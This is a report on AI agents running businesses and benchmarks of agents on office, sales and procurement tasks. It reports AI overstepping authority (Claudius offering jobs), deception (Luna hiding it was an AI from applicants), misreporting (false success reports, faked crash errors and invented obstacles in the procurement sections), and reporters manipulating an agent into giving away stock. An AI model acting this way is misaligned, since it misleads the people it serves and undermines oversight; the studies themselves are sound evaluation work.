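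When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. During a vote on the chief executive's name, a staff member convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that a human employee called Mihir had been elected to the post, and the people overseeing the project had to restore Seymour Cash as chief executive.

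To avoid these three mistakes, the agents needed to know the law, the limits of their own authority and whether a claim about other people was true. Better customer and stock records would not have prevented any of them. A person stepped in each time, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents would have stopped by themselves.

### Why the shop's results improved

Anthropic says required procedures were among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices and delivery estimates went up but became more realistic. Showing Claudius the cost of its stock made it less likely to sell at a loss. Clothius seems to have helped because it took on a separate job, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

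The supervising agent's record is much weaker. After Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the business may have become profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, a problem that also weakens AI review of AI-written court filings.

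No one can tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from tools and procedures, because Anthropic changed both. It also rewrote the instructions and added new sites, without a clear break between the two phases, and staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. Separating the effects would have required running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, in comparable offices. The evidence on procedures is still useful because Anthropic could see how Claudius's quotes changed, but it does not measure how much profit the procedures added.

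### A newsroom that emptied the machine

Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both the first and second setups in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The trial lost over $1,000, although headlines put the loss at hundreds of dollars. The reporters found this weakness only by exploiting it. In Anthropic's office, a colleague sometimes intervened before a deal went through, but the reporters were trying to make bad deals happen.

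People may not notice smaller losses that an agent causes them. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees, completing 186 deals worth about $4,000. It ran four versions in parallel and found clear differences in performance that participants could not detect, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. A company that relied on complaints would find out if its agent gave away the stock, but it probably would not find out if the agent accepted slightly worse prices for months.

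### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on 1 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Luna used Claude models, and the founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they would replace them as better ones appeared.

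Luna had only partial control. Andon Labs legally employs the workers, and its operations team still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. An automatic monitor compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

Luna lost the rota and had no staff for the day after opening, so it emailed every employee asking someone to come in. This is one of the few failures the agent seems to have noticed itself, though too late to plan around it. Luna also scheduled too few people for busy weekends and changed its approach after talking with the team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

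Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It also bought too many kinds of scented candle. The surplus was on the shelves, so anyone could discover these orders without reading a log. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Andon Labs staff had to point out errors in the merchandise, on which Luna had printed the shop's logo barely larger than a pea.

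In hiring, Luna's main failure was that it did not always tell applicants it was an AI. It interviewed about 20 people in calls of five to 15 minutes, and one learned this only after remarking that Luna's camera was off. Luna withheld the information deliberately, explaining that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might deter good candidates. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies the shop's false statements and surveillance of workers as an AI incident, a category for harm that has already occurred.

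John Torous and Jill Noorily, of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, visited in June and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

Employees catch mistakes during ordinary work. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignores instructions to check the back room because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. These corrections help the shop run, so its results overstate what Luna could do alone.

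Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. When a worker asked for a small advance, Luna offered to send the money by Venmo, although it had no account. Claudius, which ran on a much older model, had invented a Venmo account more than a year earlier.

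The shop had lost about $13,000 by Bloomberg's April report, when Luna estimated that it needed to earn around $500 a day to break even. By mid-September the balance had fallen to about $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. Entrepreneur reported in August that Luna was "down $62,000", but that would have left only $38,000. The article probably confused the remaining balance with the loss.

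The shop seems to have lost more than $40,000. Rent of $7,500 a month comes to about $41,000 over the five and a half months, before wages, and SFGate found that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the model. Unless sales were much higher than visitors' accounts suggest, Andon Labs must have covered some of the costs with other money. Visitors can see that sales are poor from screens in the shop that show them to the dollar, but the published balance is not a full set of accounts.

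### A dismissal under a forgotten policy

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs disclosed that Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker. The handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal for further lateness. Luna then lost track of the handbook. It formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder.

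Andon Labs staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own policies and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It agreed to dismissal after staff reminded it of earlier warnings and prompted it further, Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports. People at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. The worker had also left the sales floor without permission and charged snacks to the company card, so the dismissal may well have been justified.

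The people asking the questions probably influenced the firing at least as much as Luna did, although headlines said that an AI had fired a human. A remaining employee confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires (2026) and called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a manager. Andon Labs acknowledged in its write-up that Luna had "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision.

The automatic monitor may have been unable to catch this failure because it compares Luna's actions with the instructions from Andon Labs, and the attendance rule was in a handbook that Luna wrote later. A company whose agent makes its own policies would need to add each policy to what its monitor checks.

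Luna was still lenient after a change of model. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue". Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal on seven frontier models. Because every model gets the same case, this method can separate the effect of the model from that of the shop.

### A café in Stockholm

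In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged permits, suppliers and internet access, and hired baristas. Swedish bureaucracy was harder for it to deal with, because many firms required BankID, a digital identity that an AI cannot hold. According to Vedomosti, Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with a supplier that did not require BankID, instead of looking for the cheapest electricity. The contract may bind the café for years, so it is harder to undo than a bad bread order, which Mona could correct the next morning.

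In its first weeks, Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It bought too much bread on some days and missed the order on others, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that earlier orders dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, so Mona could no longer take them into account (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Requiring agents to check a stock system before ordering would address that cause.

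Memory does not explain all of Mona's mistakes. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the staff displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista complained that Mona sent messages at night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself.

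By early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its roughly $21,000 budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* and Landymore. Andon Labs hoped the losses came mostly from one-off setup costs.

Mona later cut orders too far. After finding that pastries went unsold in the summer, it stopped buying fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that does not spoil, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). The display still held no fresh food in November, by which time Mona ran on an OpenAI model. A barista said he saw office workers and families walk out at lunchtime because there was nothing to eat. The accounts would show an end to food waste, but the missing lunch sales would be much harder to trace to Mona's decision.

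The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue. In the spring the café had attracted 50 to 80 customers a day, but many of them were curious about the AI, so its early sales were a poor guide to normal trade.

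### How far the results apply to other companies

The trials covered only one shop and one café, and neither was compared with a similar business run by a person. A new gift shop paying $7,500 a month in rent might lose money under any manager. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson believes a human boss would have fired the late worker much sooner, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it. As with the court cases, the published accounts are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

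Anthropic's staff and the newsroom's reporters were trying to trick the agent, so their trials make bad deals look more common than they would be among ordinary customers. But a criminal would have had more to gain and might have tried harder. Andon Market and the café are better guides to everyday failures. The agents there mostly forgot things, ordered badly or let problems continue, even though no one had deceived them into doing so.

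Andon Labs also benefits from publicity. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing. In September the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other organisations have agents run their businesses. Andon Labs has an interest in showing that agents are capable, but strange failures also attract attention, so an incident like the toilet seat covers is more likely to become public than a slightly overpriced delivery. In mid-May, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) appeared three days after Landymore's article about the same café going out of business.

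Reports from customers, employees and visiting journalists partly correct for this, and they support the main findings of forgetfulness and weak sales. They also show how much human help the agents receive. Andon Labs approves large purchases, its staff prompted the dismissal, and clerks choose which of Luna's instructions to follow, although Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the businesses have no human "decision-makers". An agent without that help would probably have made more costly mistakes, and fewer people would have been able to notice them.

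## Simulated companies whose records are checked after each task

Conditions in Anthropic's office shop changed from week to week, which made it hard to compare agents fairly. In a simulated company, researchers invent the employees, suppliers, contracts and accounts. After each run, they check the final state of the records, restore the original versions and give the next agent the same request.

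### How the check works

In one task from OfficePrism, the simulated company built by Liu and colleagues, the agent has to switch on an out-of-office message for the main email account of the head of the design department. The request is in Chinese, like all the others, and mentions no record numbers or tools. The agent must find the department, read who heads it, list that employee's email accounts and change the main one, so each step depends on the one before.

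Every task has a hidden reference solution, a list of tool calls that fulfils the request. The grading program makes those calls on one fresh copy of the database and the agent's calls on another, then compares the results. The agent may make different calls as long as the resulting records are the same. If the request only asks for information, the records must not change. An LLM judge separately checks whether the run supports the expected answer, and its verdicts matched human ones 98.7% of the time.

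In 104 of the 420 tasks, the reference solution includes free text. Two good descriptions of the same problem rarely match word for word, so a language model checks whether the agent's text has the right facts and purpose.

Evaluators need to check the agent's reply as well as the company's records. The database check alone passed at least 73.6% of tasks in every configuration, including one that completed only 22.6% of them. When the request is just a question, an agent that does nothing still leaves the records correct.

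A language model wrote the requests, reference solutions and expected answers. A program ran each solution and rejected those that failed. Because a solution can run without errors and still be wrong, human reviewers also checked the candidates. Of the 1,135 candidates that passed the automatic checks, 574 remained after near-duplicate removal and human review, and 420 made the final set.

### Results for 124 configurations

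The tasks cover administration, finance, human resources, information technology, legal affairs, procurement and project work, and each involves only one of these functions. Liu and colleagues tested 124 configurations, using 14 models, five harnesses and two ways of presenting the tools. Pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. Kimi K3 in the ReAct harness had the highest pass rate.

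| Structure of the task | Tasks | Median pass rate | Median steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One direct request | 105 | 83.8% | 5.9 |
| Later steps use earlier results | 140 | 71.8% | 9.4 |
| Several elements combined, such as a filter, a condition and a final check | 175 | 56.6% | 16.1 |

The simplest tasks had the highest pass rate in all 124 configurations. This may be because longer tasks give agents more chances to fail, since the reference solutions average 1.5 calls for the simplest tasks and 7.7 for the most complex. If each call failed independently at the rate implied by the simplest tasks, agents would pass only about 41% of the most complex tasks, but they passed more than that. The estimate is rough because the complex tasks also have longer requests and longer expected answers.

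The two lowest scores reflect the combination of model and harness more than either model alone. In the OpenClaw harness, where the agent had to search for its tools, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 22.6% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 32.9%. With the same tool search in ReAct, they passed 73.1% and 71.0%. In OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 4.8 steps per task, compared with 12.8 for the median model, so it probably stopped before finishing most tasks. No other configuration scored below 53.6%. The harness mattered for ordinary results too, with a typical gap of 8.6 points between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses.

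Differences between business functions were larger still. On average, agents passed 80.7% of human resources tasks but only 51.6% of tasks in project work, after an adjustment for the mix of simple and complex tasks. Liu and colleagues also name legal affairs as a weak area, and they show finance and procurement only in a chart, without exact rates. The functions ranked in nearly the same order in every harness, which suggests that their records and procedures make some functions harder. An average across all functions is therefore an unreliable guide to how well an agent will handle contracts.

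Agents in real companies often have access to many more tools than a task needs. On a separate set of 150 tasks, Liu and colleagues gave the agent the tools for all seven business functions instead of just one, which raised the number of tools from 158 to 898. The pass rate fell by 5.1 percentage points when the agent received every tool description at the start, and by 3.1 points when it searched for tools as needed.

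### Wrong records and wrong values

Liu and colleagues sorted Kimi K3's 101 failed tasks by type of error in a third harness, DeepAgents, where it passed 76.0% of tasks, just below the top score. In 60% of the database failures, the agent wrote to the wrong record or entered a wrong value. In 28% it never made the required change, and in 11% it made redundant or duplicate changes. Of the faulty replies, 25% gave wrong values or names, 24% included extra items, 24% left items out, and only 4% had formatting problems. Typically, the agent picked the wrong one of two similarly named records, or used a slightly wrong filter and got too many or too few results.

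A company can find a missing change by looking for a record that should exist, but to find a wrong value in an otherwise normal record, someone has to compare the record with the original request or document.

A reader of the conversation might miss two failures by Kimi K3 in the Claude Code harness. In the first, an employee asked the agent to check the contracts of three people involved in a fraud report. If any contract expired before 31 December 2025, the agent was to file a high-priority ticket saying who was affected and when. The agent found that one contract ended on 14 August 2025, another ended on 29 October 2025, and the third person had no active contract. It then treated 29 October as later than 31 December and left that person off the ticket. It also listed the person with no active contract, following a rule it had made up.

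Both checks marked this run as a failure, but a check that only looked for a new ticket would have passed it. The same model completed the task in another harness, so the task was solvable.

In the second case, an employee back from leave asked the agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent chose the right account from two and called the right tool, but it entered the text "False" where the setting needed a true/false value. In programming languages such as Python, any non-empty text counts as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The tool returned no error, and the agent incorrectly reported success, quoting the updated record as evidence that even a careful reader would accept.

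Liu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether OfficePrism caught this error. They write that a check sensitive to data types exposes it, but the verdict printed with the case marks both the reply and the database as correct, which would make the run a success. A misprint seems the most likely explanation. However, a program that converted both values to text before comparing them could miss the error, so state checks are worth testing on a case like this.

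The email tool could have prevented the failure by rejecting text in a true/false field. In the fraud case, the system rejected the agent's first attempt at the ticket because one field held a value outside the permitted list, and the agent corrected it. The agent would probably have corrected the email field too.

### Guessed names and distracting tables

Many wrong records and values start with a faulty database query. The runs that Roig read by hand come from KAMI, a benchmark from the company Kamiwaza AI. In these runs, Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, usually guessed the names of tables and columns instead of looking them up. For example, it would query "orders" when the table was called "enterprise_orders". On one task it succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. When the task included an instruction to read the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30.

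Granite sometimes recovered from using a wrong table name after seeing the error message, but a wrong value in a filter produces no error. In some runs, Granite searched for the region "SW" without checking how the database recorded regions, and the query ran normally and returned zero. Zero was the correct answer to some test questions, so the mistake was not evident from the result alone. Granite also confused columns with similar names. When asked how many orders exceeded a certain amount, it sometimes compared that amount with the order number.

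DeepSeek V3.1 was more careful, at least on short tasks. On tasks with one question, it looked up the region codes before filtering in 27 of 30 runs, and all 30 runs succeeded. With six questions, it checked the valid values in only some columns, which helps explain why it failed about half of those runs.

Irrelevant data caused further errors. One database had six tables, but only three were needed to answer the question. DeepSeek V3.1 took the base price that it wrongly multiplied by revenue from one of the unneeded tables. Granite made the same mistake. In four other runs, Granite read the list of tables, concluded that a necessary one was missing, and saved an empty result.

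Training can reduce these errors considerably. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, while the earlier DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Roig published the analysis in December 2025 and ran the models without extended reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. But Kimi K3's failures in OfficePrism suggest that newer agents still filter data wrongly and confuse similar records.

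### Sales agents in 2025

OfficePrism has no sales function. The best-known sales tests come from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) simulated one company that sells to businesses, with about 29,000 records, and another that sells to consumers, with about 55,000. Its 19 kinds of task included qualifying sales leads, finding invalid product combinations in quotes, drawing conclusions from sales calls and sending service cases to the right queue.

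The headline success rates were about 58% when the agent received the whole request at once and about 35% when a simulated user revealed the details gradually. Both figures belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they come from different companies. The model's score fell from 58.3% to 30.0% for the company selling to consumers, and from 54.1% to 35.1% for the company selling to businesses. The researchers read 20 failed conversations and found that in 9 of them the agent had not obtained all the information it needed.

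Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents would protect confidential information. Users asked for other customers' personal data, internal sales figures or unpublished company rules, and the agent should have refused. Every model refused less than 3% of these requests. The researchers then added an instruction to refuse such requests. In single-request tests with the business-facing company, Gemini 2.5 Pro then refused 24%, but its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o Mini refused 63%, but scored only 8.5% on the ordinary questions with or without the instruction.

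An instruction not to reveal other customers' information is a weak safeguard if the agent can search every customer's records. A company could instead give the agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving.

The agents in CRMArena-Pro could search records but not change them, and the researchers graded their answers. The test could therefore detect wrong answers and leaks, but not mistakes in changing records.

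### Newer tests of customer-record agents

Salesforce's newer benchmark, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), gives agents tools to process returns, transfer money and reschedule appointments. Each of the 555 tasks has its own list of requirements, which may cover the actions the agent must take, their order, forbidden actions, the reply and the final records. Sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. For four systems the researchers examined more closely, grading only the reply would have raised the pass rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

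One failed run shows how such a gap can arise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled a $15.50 purchase correctly, taking the payment, sending a receipt and adding 155 loyalty points. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not supplied. The agent wrongly claimed that it had made up the earlier result, and later repeated the whole checkout. The run passed the checks on required actions, their order and the reply, and the LLM judge missed the contradiction in the agent's messages. The error showed only in the loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

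The customer had two transactions for one purchase, and the grading program detected this only through the points the purchase earned. CRM-Agent-Bench checks only the records listed for each task, so it might have missed the second transaction if the purchase had earned no points. OfficePrism compares the whole database and can find unexpected changes anywhere, but this works only if a task has one correct final state.

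Only 18 of the tasks concern sales, so each one changes a system's sales score by 5.6 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 12. The 125 customer support tasks were much harder. The systems passed 56% of them on average, and none passed more than 68%.

The top score has risen from 58% to 84% since 2025, but the tasks in the newer test are probably easier, so better models explain only part of the rise. Although no model took both tests, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that OpenAI released shortly before CRMArena-Pro appeared, passed 64.3% of the new tasks, a higher score than Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on the old ones.

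Banerjee and colleagues also tested agents on 165 tasks that ruled out certain actions or changes. Agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 obeyed prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of runs, but ranked 14th of the 16 systems overall. An agent that does very little rarely breaks a rule, so a company needs both figures to judge an agent.

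Agents that know a rule may still break it while trying to make a sale. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) tested eight models, most of them small or older, on rules about consent, prices, guarantees and similar matters. The models applied the rules correctly 89.9% to 99.1% of the time in single questions, but met the standard in 3.0% to 17.3% of runs in simulated Chinese-language sales conversations governed by the same rules. In one conversation, GPT-5 Mini again offered to verify a list of fees after the customer had asked it to stop selling.

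Qin and Zhao recorded completed actions in a ledger that the agent could not edit, so the agent got no credit for saying it had sent a brochure unless the ledger showed that it had. The gap between the two results exaggerates how often the models broke rules, because a conversation also failed if the agent broke no rule but did not bring it to a safe end within six turns. The researchers also did not establish that every scenario had a solution, so some failures may have been unavoidable.

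### From a pass rate to a company's own error rate

Average scores are fairly stable when simulations are repeated. Liu and colleagues ran 24 of their configurations twice more, and Kimi K3's average across its configurations went from 74.4% to 73.1% and 72.0%. Results on individual tasks vary more. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in its second round and 480 in its third, but 30 tasks had different results in the two rounds. It passed an average of 86% of tasks per round, but only 78% of tasks in all three.

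An average also depends on which tasks the designers include. The most complex group makes up 42% of OfficePrism, and Liu and colleagues chose 120 of the 420 tasks partly based on how agents performed on them in a pilot. If 80% of a company's requests were direct, 15% had dependent steps and 5% were complex, an agent with the median completion rate for each group would complete about 81% of them, compared with the overall median of 67.9%. A company would need its own request log to find its actual mix of requests.

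Simulated customers can also cause failures. In an earlier trial that Banerjee and colleagues describe, a simulated customer asked about the status of an order. Grok 4.6 asked for a PIN it did not need, and the customer made one up. The agent submitted it 18 times and ran out of time, although it had already found that the order had been delivered. A real customer might have known the PIN or given up sooner.

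None of these simulations includes the approver, accountant or supplier who might stop an error in a real company. An order with the wrong supplier number fails a state check immediately, but a real purchasing system might block it or the supplier might query it. The simulations therefore cannot show how many errors would get past a company's own controls. A colleague would probably notice the automatic reply that stayed on when writing to someone already back at work. The employee missing from the fraud alert could go unnoticed until the contract expired, because the ticket looked complete.

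## Purchasing agents tested on company tasks and in negotiations

OfficePrism and CRM-Agent-Bench use requests that their researchers wrote so that a program could grade the agents' work. Companies often give agents vaguer jobs, such as finding the cheapest set of parts that will work together. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 94 such tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business.

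### Scores on 94 company tasks

Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company, because the first description of a task usually left out most of the difficulty. One company asked for an agent to convert Word documents into a data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would also have to work out the phases of a clinical trial and the rules that trigger each patient visit. The researchers kept the requests as vague as the companies had made them. Programs grade answers with a definite result, and an LLM judge grades reports. The judge mostly agreed with two human experts.

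The test appeared in April 2026 and used six models from late 2025 and early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. The researchers ran them in four commercial harnesses, for a total of 14 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, but scored 53.45 in Codex. GPT-5.2 varied more, from 39.47 in Claude Code to 54.91 in GitHub Copilot.

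| Field | Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technology research | 11 | 48.36 | 76.36 | 62.0 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | 30.91 | 88.09 | 61.7 |
| Software engineering | 11 | 42.03 | 70.95 | 56.3 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 38.64 | 70.35 | 55.8 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 27.94 | 50.06 | 38.6 |
| Human resources | 11 | 20.18 | 38.91 | 30.0 |

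Procurement scores had the widest range. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.09 in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot and 83.35 in Claude Code, but the difference may be due to chance, because its procurement scores over three runs in Claude Code had a standard deviation of 4.72. Lu and colleagues also report 4.72 as the margin of a 95% confidence interval, but with three runs the margin should be about 12 points.

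The human resources scores are low even compared with guessing. In a typical task, the agent picks six of 24 applicants, and the score depends on how many of them the company chose to interview. If the company also chose six, random picks would score 25 on average. A low score shows that the agent disagreed with the company's recruiters, but not necessarily that it chose badly, because the recruiters' choices may not have been the best.

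A new model or harness can therefore change results a lot, but few companies can measure the change. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues invited 50 AI product companies connected with a startup accelerator to take a survey, and 27 took part. Of these, 63% had low confidence that a model or prompt update improved their product, and another 7% had no confidence. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging output, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Only three of the 27 had structured test data with automatic grading. Larger firms may well test more thoroughly.

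### Six ways the agents failed

Lu and colleagues sorted the failures into six types. In one type, an early mistake caused errors in every later step. In the clinical trial tasks, for example, an agent that used the wrong date as Day 1 also got the permitted dates for all later visits wrong.

Agents also judged poorly when the criteria were subjective. They scored two to three times higher on hiring tasks with countable requirements, such as five years of Python experience, than on tasks that asked for leadership potential. The same agent could favour technical depth in one applicant and breadth of experience in the next.

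Agents also used outdated facts when searches failed. In a task about the latest funding round of Harvey, a legal AI company, Claude Opus 4.6 described an earlier round without warning that its information might be old. It reported that Harvey had raised about $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, but the correct figures were $160 million and $8 billion.

Long reports contradicted themselves, for example by giving a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. Other reports contained reasonable analysis in an unusable format. The hiring task requires a list of applicant numbers in a particular file, so a well-argued memo naming the right six people would still fail.

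The remaining type, misread constraints, occurred in procurement. It is also the most likely of the six to end in a bad order.

### Cheap parts and unstated limits

In 20 of the 23 procurement tasks, the agent chooses electronic board cards from a catalogue of 2,000. The cards must provide every function in a requirements document at the lowest total cost. Agents often pursued the stated goal of a low price but broke limits that the document only implied. They also misread technical terms. For instance, they took a tolerance of ±10 volts as ±5, or confused a continuous rating with a peak rating, which can lead to buying a part that fails in constant use.

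Agents also tended to choose each part separately. Suppose one card costs $100 but needs a $40 fan, while another costs $120 and needs no fan. An agent that compares only the cards picks the first and spends $140 instead of $120. Lu and colleagues found that plans made this way cost 26% more on average than the best plan that considered the parts together.

The main procurement tasks are graded pass or fail, which suits a job where one wrong part can stop a machine. But a plan that works and costs slightly too much scores zero, just like one that does not work, so the score is a poor measure of how much an agent's failures would cost.

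Limits left out of an agent's instructions are often written down elsewhere, among documents that look equally official. In a purchasing task from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the agent has to choose a supplier. Only an approved document from the buyer, covering the current revision of that purchase, sets the longest acceptable delivery time. The other documents include a draft, an older revision, a supplier's recommendation and an approved limit for a different purchase. If the agent's search doesn't return the right document, the agent has no valid limit to apply and should ask the buyer.

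### An order that no supplier can fill

Some of Lu and colleagues' procurement tasks set clear limits that could not all be met at once. In most responses to these tasks, the agents invented a "best effort" plan instead of reporting that no solution existed. The researchers do not give the exact share.

For example, in the earlier laptop request, the team leader needs 20 laptops within 14 days and has $18,000. Three suppliers make offers.

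| Supplier | Price each | Delivery | Minimum order | Cost of the smallest order that covers 20 | Problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | $850 | 21 days | 10 | $17,000 | A week late |
| B | $950 | 7 days | 5 | $19,000 | $1,000 over budget |
| C | $800 | 10 days | 25 | $20,000 | $2,000 over budget |

An invented answer might recommend buying 20 laptops from supplier C, which does not sell fewer than 25. The plan would cost $16,000, leave $2,000 unspent and deliver the laptops in ten days. Its arithmetic is right, and it looks better than any real option.

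The agent should report that no order meets all the limits, even one split between suppliers. Supplier A is too slow, any order from supplier C costs at least $20,000, and supplier B charges $19,000 for 20 laptops, which is $1,000 over budget. A useful agent would add that the team leader could find another $1,000 and buy from B, wait an extra week and buy from A, or take 18 laptops from B now for $17,100. The team leader has to choose, because the agent does not know which limit is flexible.

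A simple program can tell the two answers apart. It takes the proposed quantities and checks four conditions:

- The quantities add up to at least 20.
- Each supplier's quantity is either zero or at least that supplier's minimum.
- Every supplier used can deliver within 14 days.
- The total cost is no more than $18,000.

The invented plan meets every condition except the minimum order. The program has to read the minimum from the supplier's offer, because an agent that ignored the minimum would probably leave it out of its summary too.

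This check can reject a bad plan, but it cannot confirm that no good plan exists. A few lines of reasoning are enough for three suppliers, but for 2,000 board cards a company would need optimisation software that can search the combinations or prove that none works.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of calling a solvable task impossible. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on matching problems, some of which had no solution. Models that seemed good at spotting the impossible cases often answered "no solution" to solvable ones too. A fair test of a purchasing agent would therefore include the laptop request twice, once with a budget of $18,000, which is too little, and once with $19,000, which is enough. This would catch both agents that always produce a plan and agents that give up too easily.

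The habit of producing a plan may come partly from how developers test agents. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) points out that most evaluations reward persistence and completed tasks, and rarely check whether an agent stops when it should. In one of its examples, the payment tool is missing, and an agent that recognises this early spends less than a tenth as much as one that keeps trying.

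An agent may place an order after working out that it needs none. In a run described in *Anchor* (2026), the agent correctly found that existing stock covered the only customer order it should accept. It considered whether it could create a purchase order for zero items, then created a real order that broke the rules on price, quantity and delivery.

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes other agents that could not satisfy all their rules at once and hid the conflict by blaming obstacles that did not exist. A banking agent running on GPT-4o, an older model, printed fake error messages to imitate a crash when a user threatened it. A purchasing agent might similarly claim that a supplier's website was down, and the team leader would then wait for the website instead of finding another $1,000.

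### Stating the right problem

A feasibility check can only test the limits written into it, so someone has to find those limits first. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find them in 31 planning tasks from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. The agent gets the client's files and a short brief, and can question a simulated client who knows the business but offers no mathematical help. A hidden program then checks the agent's plan against the client's requirements.

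Eleven models attempted each task five times in Claude Code. The share of valid plans ranged from 45% for Tencent's Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6. Each model's valid plans averaged between 97% and 101% of the quality of the solutions that human experts had delivered to the clients. These averages cannot be used to rank the models, because each covers only the tasks that model solved. They do suggest that invalid plans reduce agents' performance much more than mediocre ones do.

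Many plans were invalid because the agent had misunderstood a constraint, the client's objective, or what the client would know at the time of each decision. For example, a program with no bugs could find the lowest purchase price when the client wanted the lowest total cost, including storage. Programming and delivery errors were the largest category for only two of the eleven models.

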